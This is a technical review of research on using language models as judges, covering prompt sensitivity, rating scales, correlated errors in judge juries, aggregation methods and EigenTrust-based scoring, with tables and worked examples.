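"Latent quality" is too strong a name for θ, because the model uses only the judge's own scores. If a judge consistently gives longer responses higher scores, θ will largely measure length.

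An invented example shows what α adds to an average. Two prompts use a three-point scale with thresholds at −1 and 1. Prompt A has an α of 3, and prompt B has an α of 0.5.

| Answer | Quality | Expected score, prompt A | Expected score, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2 | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Middling | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Strong | 2 | 2.95 | 2.44 |
| Average | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In a single run, prompt A scores the strong answer above the weak one 99.8% of the time. Prompt B does so 63% of the time, gives them equal scores 27% of the time and scores the weak one higher 10% of the time. The average alone doesn't show this difference.

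### Two diagnostics and what they miss

Choi and colleagues derive two diagnostics from the fitted model. The first, *prompt consistency*, measures how much prompts differ in how precisely their scores indicate latent quality. For each prompt, they group the answers by score, measure how much latent quality varies within each group, and average the results over the groups. Prompt consistency is the standard deviation of these averages across prompts, divided by their mean. Lower is better, and the cut-off is 0.1.

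Prompt consistency can miss a uniform shift in scores. If a rewording lowered every score by exactly one point, each group would contain the same answers as before, so prompt consistency would be a perfect 0 even though the trust score had dropped by a point. The fitted thresholds would reveal the shift, but the diagnostic doesn't use them.

The second diagnostic, *marginal reliability*, compares real differences with uncertainty:

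ρ = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty of each estimate)

A value of 0.7, the cut-off, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between answers and 30% is estimation error.

The experiment used seven judges from the Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 families, all at temperature zero. Each judge received the original prompt and three lightly edited versions: one with typos in prominent words, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Choi and colleagues regard any larger rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own test. They did not repeat identical prompts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be random variation between runs.

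No judge passed both tests on every criterion. The best results came from SummEval summaries, where only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed. No combination passed for images graded with a method called VIEScore, because prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Reliability on the same images was excellent (0.80 to 0.96), but the scores had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.25 to 0.22), so high reliability is not evidence that a judge measures what people care about.

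Low reliability isn't always a fault either. On factual consistency in SummEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest reliability of the seven judges (0.55) but the highest correlation with human ratings (0.75). GPT-4o had the highest reliability (0.91) but a correlation of only 0.61. Most of the summaries are probably consistent with their articles, so an accurate judge gives nearly all of them the same mark, which lowers its reliability score.

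### Detailed instructions and longer scales

Choi and colleagues then changed the instructions and the scale for scoring replies in TopicalChat. The detailed instructions explained what each criterion meant and what should lower the score. The table shows averages over the seven judges and three criteria: naturalness, coherence and engagingness.

| Version of the prompt | Prompt consistency (lower is better) | Marginal reliability |
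|---|---|---|
| Original, three levels | about 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Original with five levels | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Original with seven levels | about 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning and five levels | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Detailed instructions mainly steadied the scores, while longer scales mainly raised reliability. But no version brought average prompt consistency, where lower values mean steadier scores, below 0.1. Choi and colleagues say that asking for reasoning brought a further improvement. That is true on average for six of the judges, but it roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency, from 0.20 to 0.41, which cancelled the gain in the overall average.

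The comparison of scales is imperfect because the original prompt, as printed, specifies scores from 1 to 5 in its instructions but from 1 to 3 in its answer format.

The number of levels also limits how much of the variation in quality a score can capture. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect judge with ideally placed thresholds captures 64% of the variance with two levels, 81% with three, 92% with five and 96% with seven. The averages for three and five levels, 0.80 and 0.93, are very close to these limits. Several prompts with slightly different thresholds can together go a little higher, because they sort the replies into finer groups. The gain from five levels is therefore about what you would expect from any judge that scores consistently, even one that scores replies purely by length, so it doesn't show that people would recognise the extra distinctions.

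The same limit helps explain why reliability on TopicalChat is lowest for understandability (0.34 to 0.53), which has only two levels. If 90% of replies pass, even a perfect yes-or-no judge captures only 34% of the variance. A cut-off of 0.7 is unsuitable for such a criterion.

### Whether 0 to 5 is the best scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. It measured agreement by the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

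They first tested whether six judges agreed with themselves across the three scales, after converting every score to a range from 0 to 1. The judges were mostly consistent on tasks with fairly clear answers, with average agreement of about 0.94 for sentence similarity and 0.95 for toxic language. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, average agreement was only 0.74, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges ran at temperature 1, and the comparison has no baseline from repeated runs on the same scale, so randomness accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

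Twelve graduate students then rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The next table shows how well the six judges' average ratings agreed with the students' average ratings.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
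| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The judges agreed most with people on the 0 to 5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But its lead over the 0 to 100 scale is small, and with 150 items, an agreement estimate of 0.853 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. The estimated difference between the scales is somewhat more precise because they were compared on the same items. The advantage also didn't hold for every judge, since Mistral agreed more with people on the 0 to 100 scale and Llama did equally well on both.

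The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale may have more to do with the students than with the judges. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others. But agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The result may not carry over to other raters, because it seems to depend on how six people used the scale.

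The study also can't show how many levels a scale should have, because it tested only the size of the numbers. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, and the MT-Bench prompt explicitly allowed one decimal place, which makes 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. Choi and colleagues did test the number of levels.

More levels can help when the goal is to rank items. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked models to score documents by their relevance to a search query. Showing a model the whole list to sort generally produces better rankings than having it score one document at a time. With enough levels, however, the gap was small and often not statistically significant. This is compatible with the ELITR-Bench result, since fine distinctions can be too noisy to trust individually and still improve a ranking on average.

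### How the numbers themselves affect the score

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of scales, though without human ratings. They converted all scores to a 0–100 range and compared each scale with 0–5. For the same answer, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. These figures include ordinary noise between runs and scales that hardly anyone would choose, such as 0.74–1.48, which moved 24.0% of scores by more than 10 points. The common 0–10 scale moved 9.6% of scores by more than 10 points.

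Even that ordinary switch lowered the average trust score on Arena-Hard from 97.4 to 93.3, although the answers and criteria were the same. Overall, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

The odd scales show why this happens. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it is a round number near the top. Converted to a score out of 100, 7.0 becomes 80, while the judge's usual 5 out of 5 becomes 100.

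Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response is a partial remedy. Without this instruction, 64.8% of scores for mathematics problems on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale. With it, only 3.2% did. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Kim and colleagues count the closer match as an improvement, but the judge gave nearly everything full marks on the 0 to 5 scale, so the instruction may also restore that ceiling effect.

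A judge's scores can also change without the judge becoming worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues tested 17 judges on science and competition mathematics questions with known answers. They calculated how often each judge scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. They also counted how many scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 scales.

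| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 99.1% |

Stronger judges tended to do better on both measures, but Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers better than Qwen3 8B did, even though its scores changed far more often. A team might reasonably prefer Gemma for comparing models on a single fixed scale, but should not prefer it for combining scores from different scales.

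### When scores contradict pairwise choices

A judge may give one answer a 4 and another a 3, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this happens on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. On a five-point scale, scores conflicted with direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

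The definition of a conflict is broad enough to include cases where the higher-scored answer only ties in the comparison and cases where both answers get the same score but the judge prefers one. A five-point scale cannot record a slight difference between two good answers, so a judge that gives both a 4 and finds one slightly better is not contradicting itself.

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses the judge's whole probability distribution instead of the single score it prints. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each number on the scale. Their method, TrustJudge, works in four steps:

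1. Ask for a score on a 100-point scale.
2. Read the values that the model assigns to each possible score.
3. Rescale these values so that they form probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability, add up the results and convert the total back to the original scale.

Suppose the judge scores two answers on a five-point scale, and each has a 60% chance of getting a 4. The remaining 40% is the chance of a 5 for the first answer and a 3 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

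The share of conflicting pairs fell with each part of the method, and fell furthest with both:

| Judge | Five-point score | With probabilities | With a 100-point scale | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Any method that breaks ties would produce some of this improvement. A coin toss would resolve about half of the conflicts in which the scores were equal but the judge had a preference. If such conflicts made up 17 of the 23.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, coin tosses alone would produce the whole reduction. Wang and colleagues don't report how many conflicts were of this kind.

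TrustJudge's accuracy test is better evidence than the drop in conflicts, and its results are modest. Across four judges and two scales, TrustJudge's score was closer to a human-checked reference score than the ordinary score was in 45% to 57% of cases. The probabilities probably contain some extra information about quality, but much less than the drop in conflicts suggests.

The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Averaging many runs of the same prompt approximates the same expected score but costs more. Neither approach corrects for a prompt that makes the judge too strict or too lenient.

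## Whether a jury cancels an error in its shared prompt

Averaging reduces only the errors that judges make independently, so a bigger jury helps less when its judges share more of their error.

### A simple model of the jury's error

Suppose n judges read the same prompt and score the same answer. Each score is the right score plus three errors:

score from judge j = right score + s + r_j + e_j

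The shared error, s, comes from a flaw in the prompt, such as a missing criterion, and is the same for every judge. The reading error, r_j, comes from how judge j interprets the prompt. The last term, e_j, is noise that changes from run to run. Under the model's assumptions, these errors are independent and average zero over the wordings, judges and runs that a team might have used.

The jury's mean score contains the whole of s but only the average of the n reading errors and the n noise terms. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, so

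variance of the jury's error = σ_s² + (σ_r² + σ_e²) / n

where the σ terms are the standard deviations of the three errors. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 points, a single judge has a typical error of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.64, and a jury of nine has √(0.09 + 0.32/9) = 0.35. No jury that reads this one prompt gets below 0.3, however large it is.

Using several wordings can reduce the error below that floor. If three judges read each of three wordings, and the wordings' errors are independent, the shared variance falls to a third of its value. The error is then √(0.09/3 + 0.32/9) = 0.26, with the same number of calls.

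| Set-up | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.64 |
| One judge, averaged over very many runs | 0.50 |
| Three judges, one wording | 0.44 |
| Nine judges, one wording | 0.35 |
| Unlimited judges, one wording | 0.30 |
| Nine judges, three wordings | 0.26 |
| Nine judges, nine wordings | 0.21 |

The wordings' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because paraphrases of one prompt share its omissions. If none of the three wordings mentions accuracy, splitting the jury among them cannot restore that criterion. If half of the shared variance is common to all three wordings, the error is 0.31, only slightly lower than with one wording. The model also assumes that the wordings are equally good. A team that already has a good prompt may gain nothing by adding two worse ones. When Rahmani and colleagues pooled one small model's verdicts from three prompts, the result was no better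 than with the best prompt alone.

With pass-or-fail verdicts and a majority vote, a jury can make a shared error worse. Suppose an unclear rubric gives every judge an independent 70% chance of failing a certain good answer. A majority of a nine-judge jury will then fail it about 90% of the time.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

Dividing the variance of one judge's error by the variance of the jury's error gives the number of effective votes. For the nine judges in the example, it is 0.41 / 0.126, or about 3.3. The *Kish formula*, from survey statistics, gives the same answer from the correlation ρ between two judges' errors:

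effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is the shared fraction of the variance, 0.09 / 0.41 = 0.22. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.6 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine read the same prompt and decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came from MNLI, a standard collection for this task, and each had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common human label. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

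The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges had 1.96 on average, and by the formula, adding more similar judges could never raise the number above 2.6. Li and colleagues similarly estimated about two effective votes for 32 judges.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the jury's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it slightly.

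The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Han and Kim also found that agreement between judges can rise without bringing the jury's judgments closer to people's.

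### Whether better aggregation recovers the loss

Kohli also simulated a jury whose members had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. On MNLI, the simulated jury was right 94.0% of the time, while the real one was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli then tried to close this gap with better ways of combining the votes, on MNLI and three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two answers.

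| Percentage correct | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

The classic Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Weighting judges' votes by accuracy requires the correct labels. These two methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. A third method, which accounts for correlations between judges, recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

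Putting all the weight on the best single judge recovers 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Finding that judge requires labels, and Kohli picked it after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. But a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is too large to be luck. Weighting by accuracy failed here because it gave the weaker judges nearly as much weight as the best one.

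Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, on seven sets of graded answers, no jury that used the median score was clearly more accurate than its best judge. They then took 83 answers that another kind of automatic grader, a decision model called Jev, had confidently graded wrong. The median of three language models was the same wrong grade on 82 of them. A grade counted as wrong if it differed from the human label, so some of these errors may be in the labels.

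Ambiguous items explain part of the correlation in Kohli's data. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the annotators would have 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The estimate treats them as answering separately, but an ambiguous item leads many of them to err at once. By the Kish formula, these figures imply correlations of 0.08 and 0.16, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. Ambiguity might therefore account for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

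The number of effective votes can also overstate a jury's reliability. The correlation reflects only errors that rise and fall together from one answer to the next. If a prompt makes every judge score every answer one point too low, this constant error doesn't affect the correlation. A jury could therefore have many effective votes and still produce a trust score that is one point too low.

### Whether different prompts make judges more independent

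Kohli repeated the MNLI experiment with other prompts and settings:

| Condition | Effective votes | Jury accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning before the verdict) | 1.94 | 69.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.17 | 71.8% |

Kohli takes the stable figures as evidence that the correlation doesn't come from the prompt. But in every condition, all nine judges received the same new wording. In the model above, this replaces one shared error with another of about the same size, so the correlation should stay the same even if the prompt caused all of it. The result shows that a team can't make its judges more independent by rewording the prompt for everyone, but the experiment didn't test a jury whose members read different prompts.

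Kohli's data could provide that test without new calls, since the same judges graded the same items under each wording. One could combine three judges' verdicts from the original run, three other judges' verdicts from the reworded run, and the remaining three judges' verdicts from the run with reversed labels. Only nine of the 36 pairs of judges would then share a wording. If wording caused all the correlation, and the three wordings' errors were independent, the average correlation would fall to about 0.10 and the jury would have about 5.1 effective votes. If wording caused none of it, the number of effective votes would stay near 2.2.

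There is one hint that the judges misread the prompt in the same way. The prompt asks for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" without defining them. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling something a contradiction when people did not, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. The lack of a definition could cause this, but so could habits the models picked up from training data that uses the same labels.

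*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compared mixed-prompt and single-prompt juries at predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on real users. Juries with eight votes from each of two prompts did no better, within the margin of error, than juries with 16 votes from a single prompt. Mixing two models didn't help either. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the real outcomes.

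Wording may not have been the main problem in that task, because judges can't see how users behave and no prompt can supply that information. But in Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where wording mattered more, giving three judges five wordings instead of one made the ratings harder to game.

### Replacing the mean with a median

Several research groups have tried to improve on the plain average, each with a method that removes a different kind of error. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses judges that occasionally fail completely, for example by returning an unreadable reply that the software records as 0, or by giving everything top marks. If three judges' scores are 4, 4 and 0, the mean is 2.7 but the median is still 4.

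Judges often score several criteria at once, so RoPoLL combines their scores using the *geometric median*. This method treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. It helps when a judge's combination of scores is odd even though no single score is. With one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

To test the method, the researchers collected scores from 13 open-weight judges and replaced some of the scores with false ones. In one test, they replaced 30% of a three-judge jury's scores with random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks. On a dataset scored from 0 to 4, the typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Without any false scores, the geometric median raised the error only slightly, by at most 6.4%.

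Some of the more striking results mean less than they seem to. Three small judges beat a single model with 18 times as many parameters, but the researchers had corrupted 30% of the large model's scores too, and it had no other judges to outvote the false ones. In another test, the geometric median cut the error from 4,951 to 9.2. Both errors are too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 4, and software that rejects scores outside that range would have prevented the problem.

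RoPoLL can correct a prompt error that affects a minority of the judges, such as an answer format that only one model fails to follow. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, had this problem in one multilingual dataset, where it gave unreadable replies to 33% of the items.

A jury doesn't cancel an error that all its judges share. If a prompt lowers every judge's score by one point, the geometric median falls by one point too. The theory behind the method rules out such errors by assuming that working judges are right on average and that failing judges are a minority. When a prompt misleads most of the jury, the median can be less accurate than the mean. If an answer deserves a 4, but six of nine judges give it a 2 and the other three give it a 4, the mean is 2.7 and the median is 2. Acharya and colleagues used a single rubric format throughout and acknowledge that they didn't test sensitivity to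 the prompt's format.

The researchers recommend juries of about three because their judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 to 0.71, which by the Kish formula would cap a jury at 1.4 to 2.0 effective votes. But the formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, and two excellent judges would have highly correlated scores simply because both were right. The researchers' other measure is more suitable because it is based on whether two judges both come close to the reference score. By that measure, three judges have about 1.5 effective votes.

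### Giving more weight to consistent judges

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate how reliable each judge is without any human labels. Their judges compare answers in pairs and give a probability that one is better than the other. The method extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, by adding a number d_k for each judge:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B) / d_k))

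Here q_A and q_B are the estimated qualities of the two answers. A small d_k means the judge distinguishes sharply between them. If A is better by one unit, a judge with a d_k of 0.5 prefers it with probability 88%, while a judge with a d_k of 2 does so with probability 62%. The software estimates the qualities and the reliabilities together by finding the values that best fit all the comparisons.

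In tests with eight small open models, the rankings matched human ones better than simple averages did. On SummEval's news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.45 for averaged probabilities, 0.49 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.51 for the model that included the judges' reliabilities. Most of the improvement came from fitting a single consistent ranking. The best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.50 on its own with the ordinary model, so the other seven added almost nothing.

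The method reduces the influence of noisy judges. Across the eight models, a judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely the judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and at 0.72 with how well the judge matched human ratings.

The method can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If the prompt leads them all to favour long answers, the comparisons fit the formula just as well when the "quality" of each answer includes a bonus for length, and nothing in the data shows that the bonus doesn't belong there. The judge that follows the bias most strictly gets the most weight, while a judge that is less affected by it disagrees with the rest and will probably look unreliable. Any trust weighting that rewards agreement has the same weakness. Qian and colleagues themselves warn that better agreement doesn't mean the judges' shared biases are gone.

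Their procedure does remove one shared error before any weighting. They run every comparison in both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels a preference for the first answer even if all the judges have it. This works because the order changes while the answers stay the same. Using several wordings of the prompt follows the same principle, but it can't cover every possible wording the way two runs cover both orders.

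*CARE* (2026) tries to find shared errors from the scores alone. It models the scores as a combination of quality and hidden factors that also influence the judges, such as length or style. Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25% for an earlier version and argues, without testing it, that this approach faces the same limits as the others. Of the methods that need no human labels, *CARE* has the best chance of detecting a shared error, because a preference for length, for example, leaves a pattern in the scores. But if two factors influence every judge, the scores alone don't show which one is quality, so the method must rely on assumptions or outside information. It also can't recover a criterion that every prompt omits, because the judges may never have considered it.

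### Choosing judges for each answer

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Jury-on-Demand, a method that uses human scores to choose a jury for each answer. For each of ten judges, a model is trained to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human's, based on features of the text such as its length, complexity and topic. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

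Jury-on-Demand chooses judges for each answer, which removes errors that affect some judges on some kinds of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often gave full marks to long answers that their sources did not support, so the system rarely chose it for long answers. On this task, Kendall's tau with human scores was 0.68 for Jury-on-Demand, 0.58 for the average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. A fixed jury with weights fitted to the same human scores reached 0.65, so choosing judges for each answer added 0.03. On the completeness of summaries, a plain average of the four or five best judges did as well as Jury-on-Demand (0.48 against at most 0.47). The advantage can also disappear on new material. When the researchers left SummEval out of the training data for another summary task and tested on it, the system scored 0.63 and a fixed jury 0.68.

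Because the system learns from human scores, it can detect that all ten judges are unreliable on a certain kind of answer, but the final score doesn't use this information. The weights always add up to one, so if every judge's predicted reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the weights stay the same. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the judges' scores. If the right score is 2 and every judge gives a 4, the result is 4. The predictions would be more useful as a warning, since they were lower on answers that the jury got wrong.

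Li and colleagues also tested a second prompt, which left out the list of valid scores. About 30% of the judges' scores changed by one point, but on average 3.5 of the four chosen judges stayed the same. For 89% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score matched the human score under both prompts or under neither. The researchers conclude that the system is highly robust to changes in the prompt. They also say that the jury's final scores barely changed, but they give no figure. But choosing the same judges doesn't protect the result if their scores move together, and any item that Gemini gets wrong under both prompts counts toward the 89%.

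They also tried to correct each judge's scores by fitting a rising curve that maps its scores to the human scores. Unlike choosing judges, this can remove a shared error, because it can turn every judge's 4 into a 2. Kendall's tau rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. But tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not have shown a benefit from correcting a jury that was equally strict with every answer.

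### Learning to undo a distorted scale

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of correction against simulated rubric errors. Each of its ten judges has its own rubric, for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. A small statistical model learns to predict an overall preference score from the ten judges' scores. On 2,000 answers, the model explained about 58% of the variation in the preference scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores.

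To imitate the effect of rewording, the researchers distorted the judges' scores by making judges harsher or more generous, pushing scores towards the middle of the scale, or shifting them all up or down. The simple average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. If a rubric makes a judge one point too strict, a learned combination can add the point back. This would work even if all ten judges shared the error, because the correction comes from outside labels rather than from the other judges. The labels need to cover answers scored with the current rubric, since a correction learned for the old wording may be wrong for the new one.

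The simulation covers only the easiest kind of error, distortions that preserve the order of a judge's scores. Real rewording often changes which answer scores higher. If a rubric omits accuracy, a true answer and a false one may get identical scores, and no formula can separate them using those scores alone. In this system, the truthfulness judge might still tell them apart, which is an advantage of giving judges different rubrics.

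The correction also depends on the quality of the labels. Sprejer and colleagues took theirs from a language model that played 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. When they made half of these simulated raters consistently score up to two points too high or too low, or avoid extreme scores, the share of variation explained fell below 40%. Random noise lowered it less. The harmlessness judge contributed little to the predictions, apparently because the simulated raters paid little attention to harm. The raters were also following prompts, so an error in those prompts could enter the labels, and a model trained on them would learn to reproduce it.

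## How prompt errors pass into EigenTrust scores

In EigenTrust, models grade each other's answers, and the grades a model receives determine how much weight its verdicts carry. A flaw in the evaluation prompt can therefore distort both the scores and the weights.

### From file sharing to language models

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses the problem of fake files in networks where users download files directly from one another. Each user, or *peer*, counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this step, a dishonest peer could give its friends unlimited trust. These shares form a matrix C, in which row i shows how peer i divides its trust.

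A peer that wants to know about a stranger can ask the peers it trusts, then the peers that they trust, and so on, always giving more weight to the more trusted ones. If it continues long enough, it arrives at the same scores as everyone else. These scores, t, satisfy

t = tC

Each peer's score is therefore the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers who give it. This makes t the left principal eigenvector of C. If someone moves from peer to peer at random, choosing each next peer in proportion to the current peer's trust in it, t_j is the share of time they spend at peer j in the long run. Such a walk is a *Markov chain*, and t is its *stationary distribution*.

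EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. As a further safeguard, Kamvar and colleagues chose a few peers to trust in advance, such as the network's designers, and made every peer give them some of its trust. They call these pre-trusted peers essential for stopping a dishonest group from keeping all the trust among its own members.

### How EigenBench computes a score

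Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, used EigenTrust to measure how well language models follow a set of values. A written list of criteria, which they call a *constitution*, serves as the rubric. One criterion for kindness is "Prefer the response that considers impacts on all potentially affected parties". The procedure has six steps:

1. Two models answer the same scenario, such as a question from the forum r/AskReddit. They don't see the constitution or know that anyone will judge them.
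2. A judge from the same group of models reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each answer.
3. The judge compares the answers, with its reflections beside them, and picks one or declares a tie. It does this in both orders, and the software records a tie if the two choices conflict.
4. A statistical model estimates how strong each judge finds each model's answers.
5. These strengths become a trust matrix, with one row per judge.
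6. The left eigenvector of the matrix gives the scores.

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Qian and colleagues did, but adds ties. If judge i sees strengths s_ij and s_ik in models j and k, the chances of a win for j, a win for k and a tie are in the proportions

s_ij : s_ik : λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)

where λ_i is the judge's tendency to declare ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a λ of 1, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 2, so the stronger model wins 57% of the time, the weaker one wins 14%, and 29% are ties.

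The strengths can differ from judge to judge because the statistical model allows for several readings of the constitution. It gives each judge a *lens*, a list of numbers for how much weight the judge gives each hidden aspect of the values, and each language model a *disposition*, which measures how much of each aspect its answers show. But the fit doesn't indicate which reading the constitution's writer intended.

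In step 5, the entry T_ij is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all N:

T_ij = (s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_{k≠j} √(s_ij s_ik)) / (the same expression summed over all models)

Chang and colleagues compare the last step to a rotating office. Each judge hands over to the model whose answer it likes best, and a model's score t_j is the share of time it spends as judge. They convert this share to an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess:

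Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

A model with an equal share of the trust gets 1500, and twice the share is worth 120 points more.

This procedure removes one kind of prompt error. A wording that makes judges harsher towards every answer would lower an average score, but it doesn't affect EigenBench scores if judges still make the same choice between two answers. However, the scores are only relative, so if all the models became less kind to the same degree, their ratings could stay the same.

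### Whether a well-aligned model is a good judge

EigenBench uses EigenTrust to give more weight to the judgments of high-scoring models. Chang and colleagues say they chose it on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour fits it.

There is good reason to doubt that models whose answers are well liked are also good judges. A model can give kind advice because of how its developer trained it and still be poor at explaining which of two replies is kinder. The link is especially weak for prompt errors, because the models answer without seeing the constitution, so their answers are no evidence of how well they would read it. A model that misunderstands a criterion keeps its full weight as a judge as long as the others like its answers.

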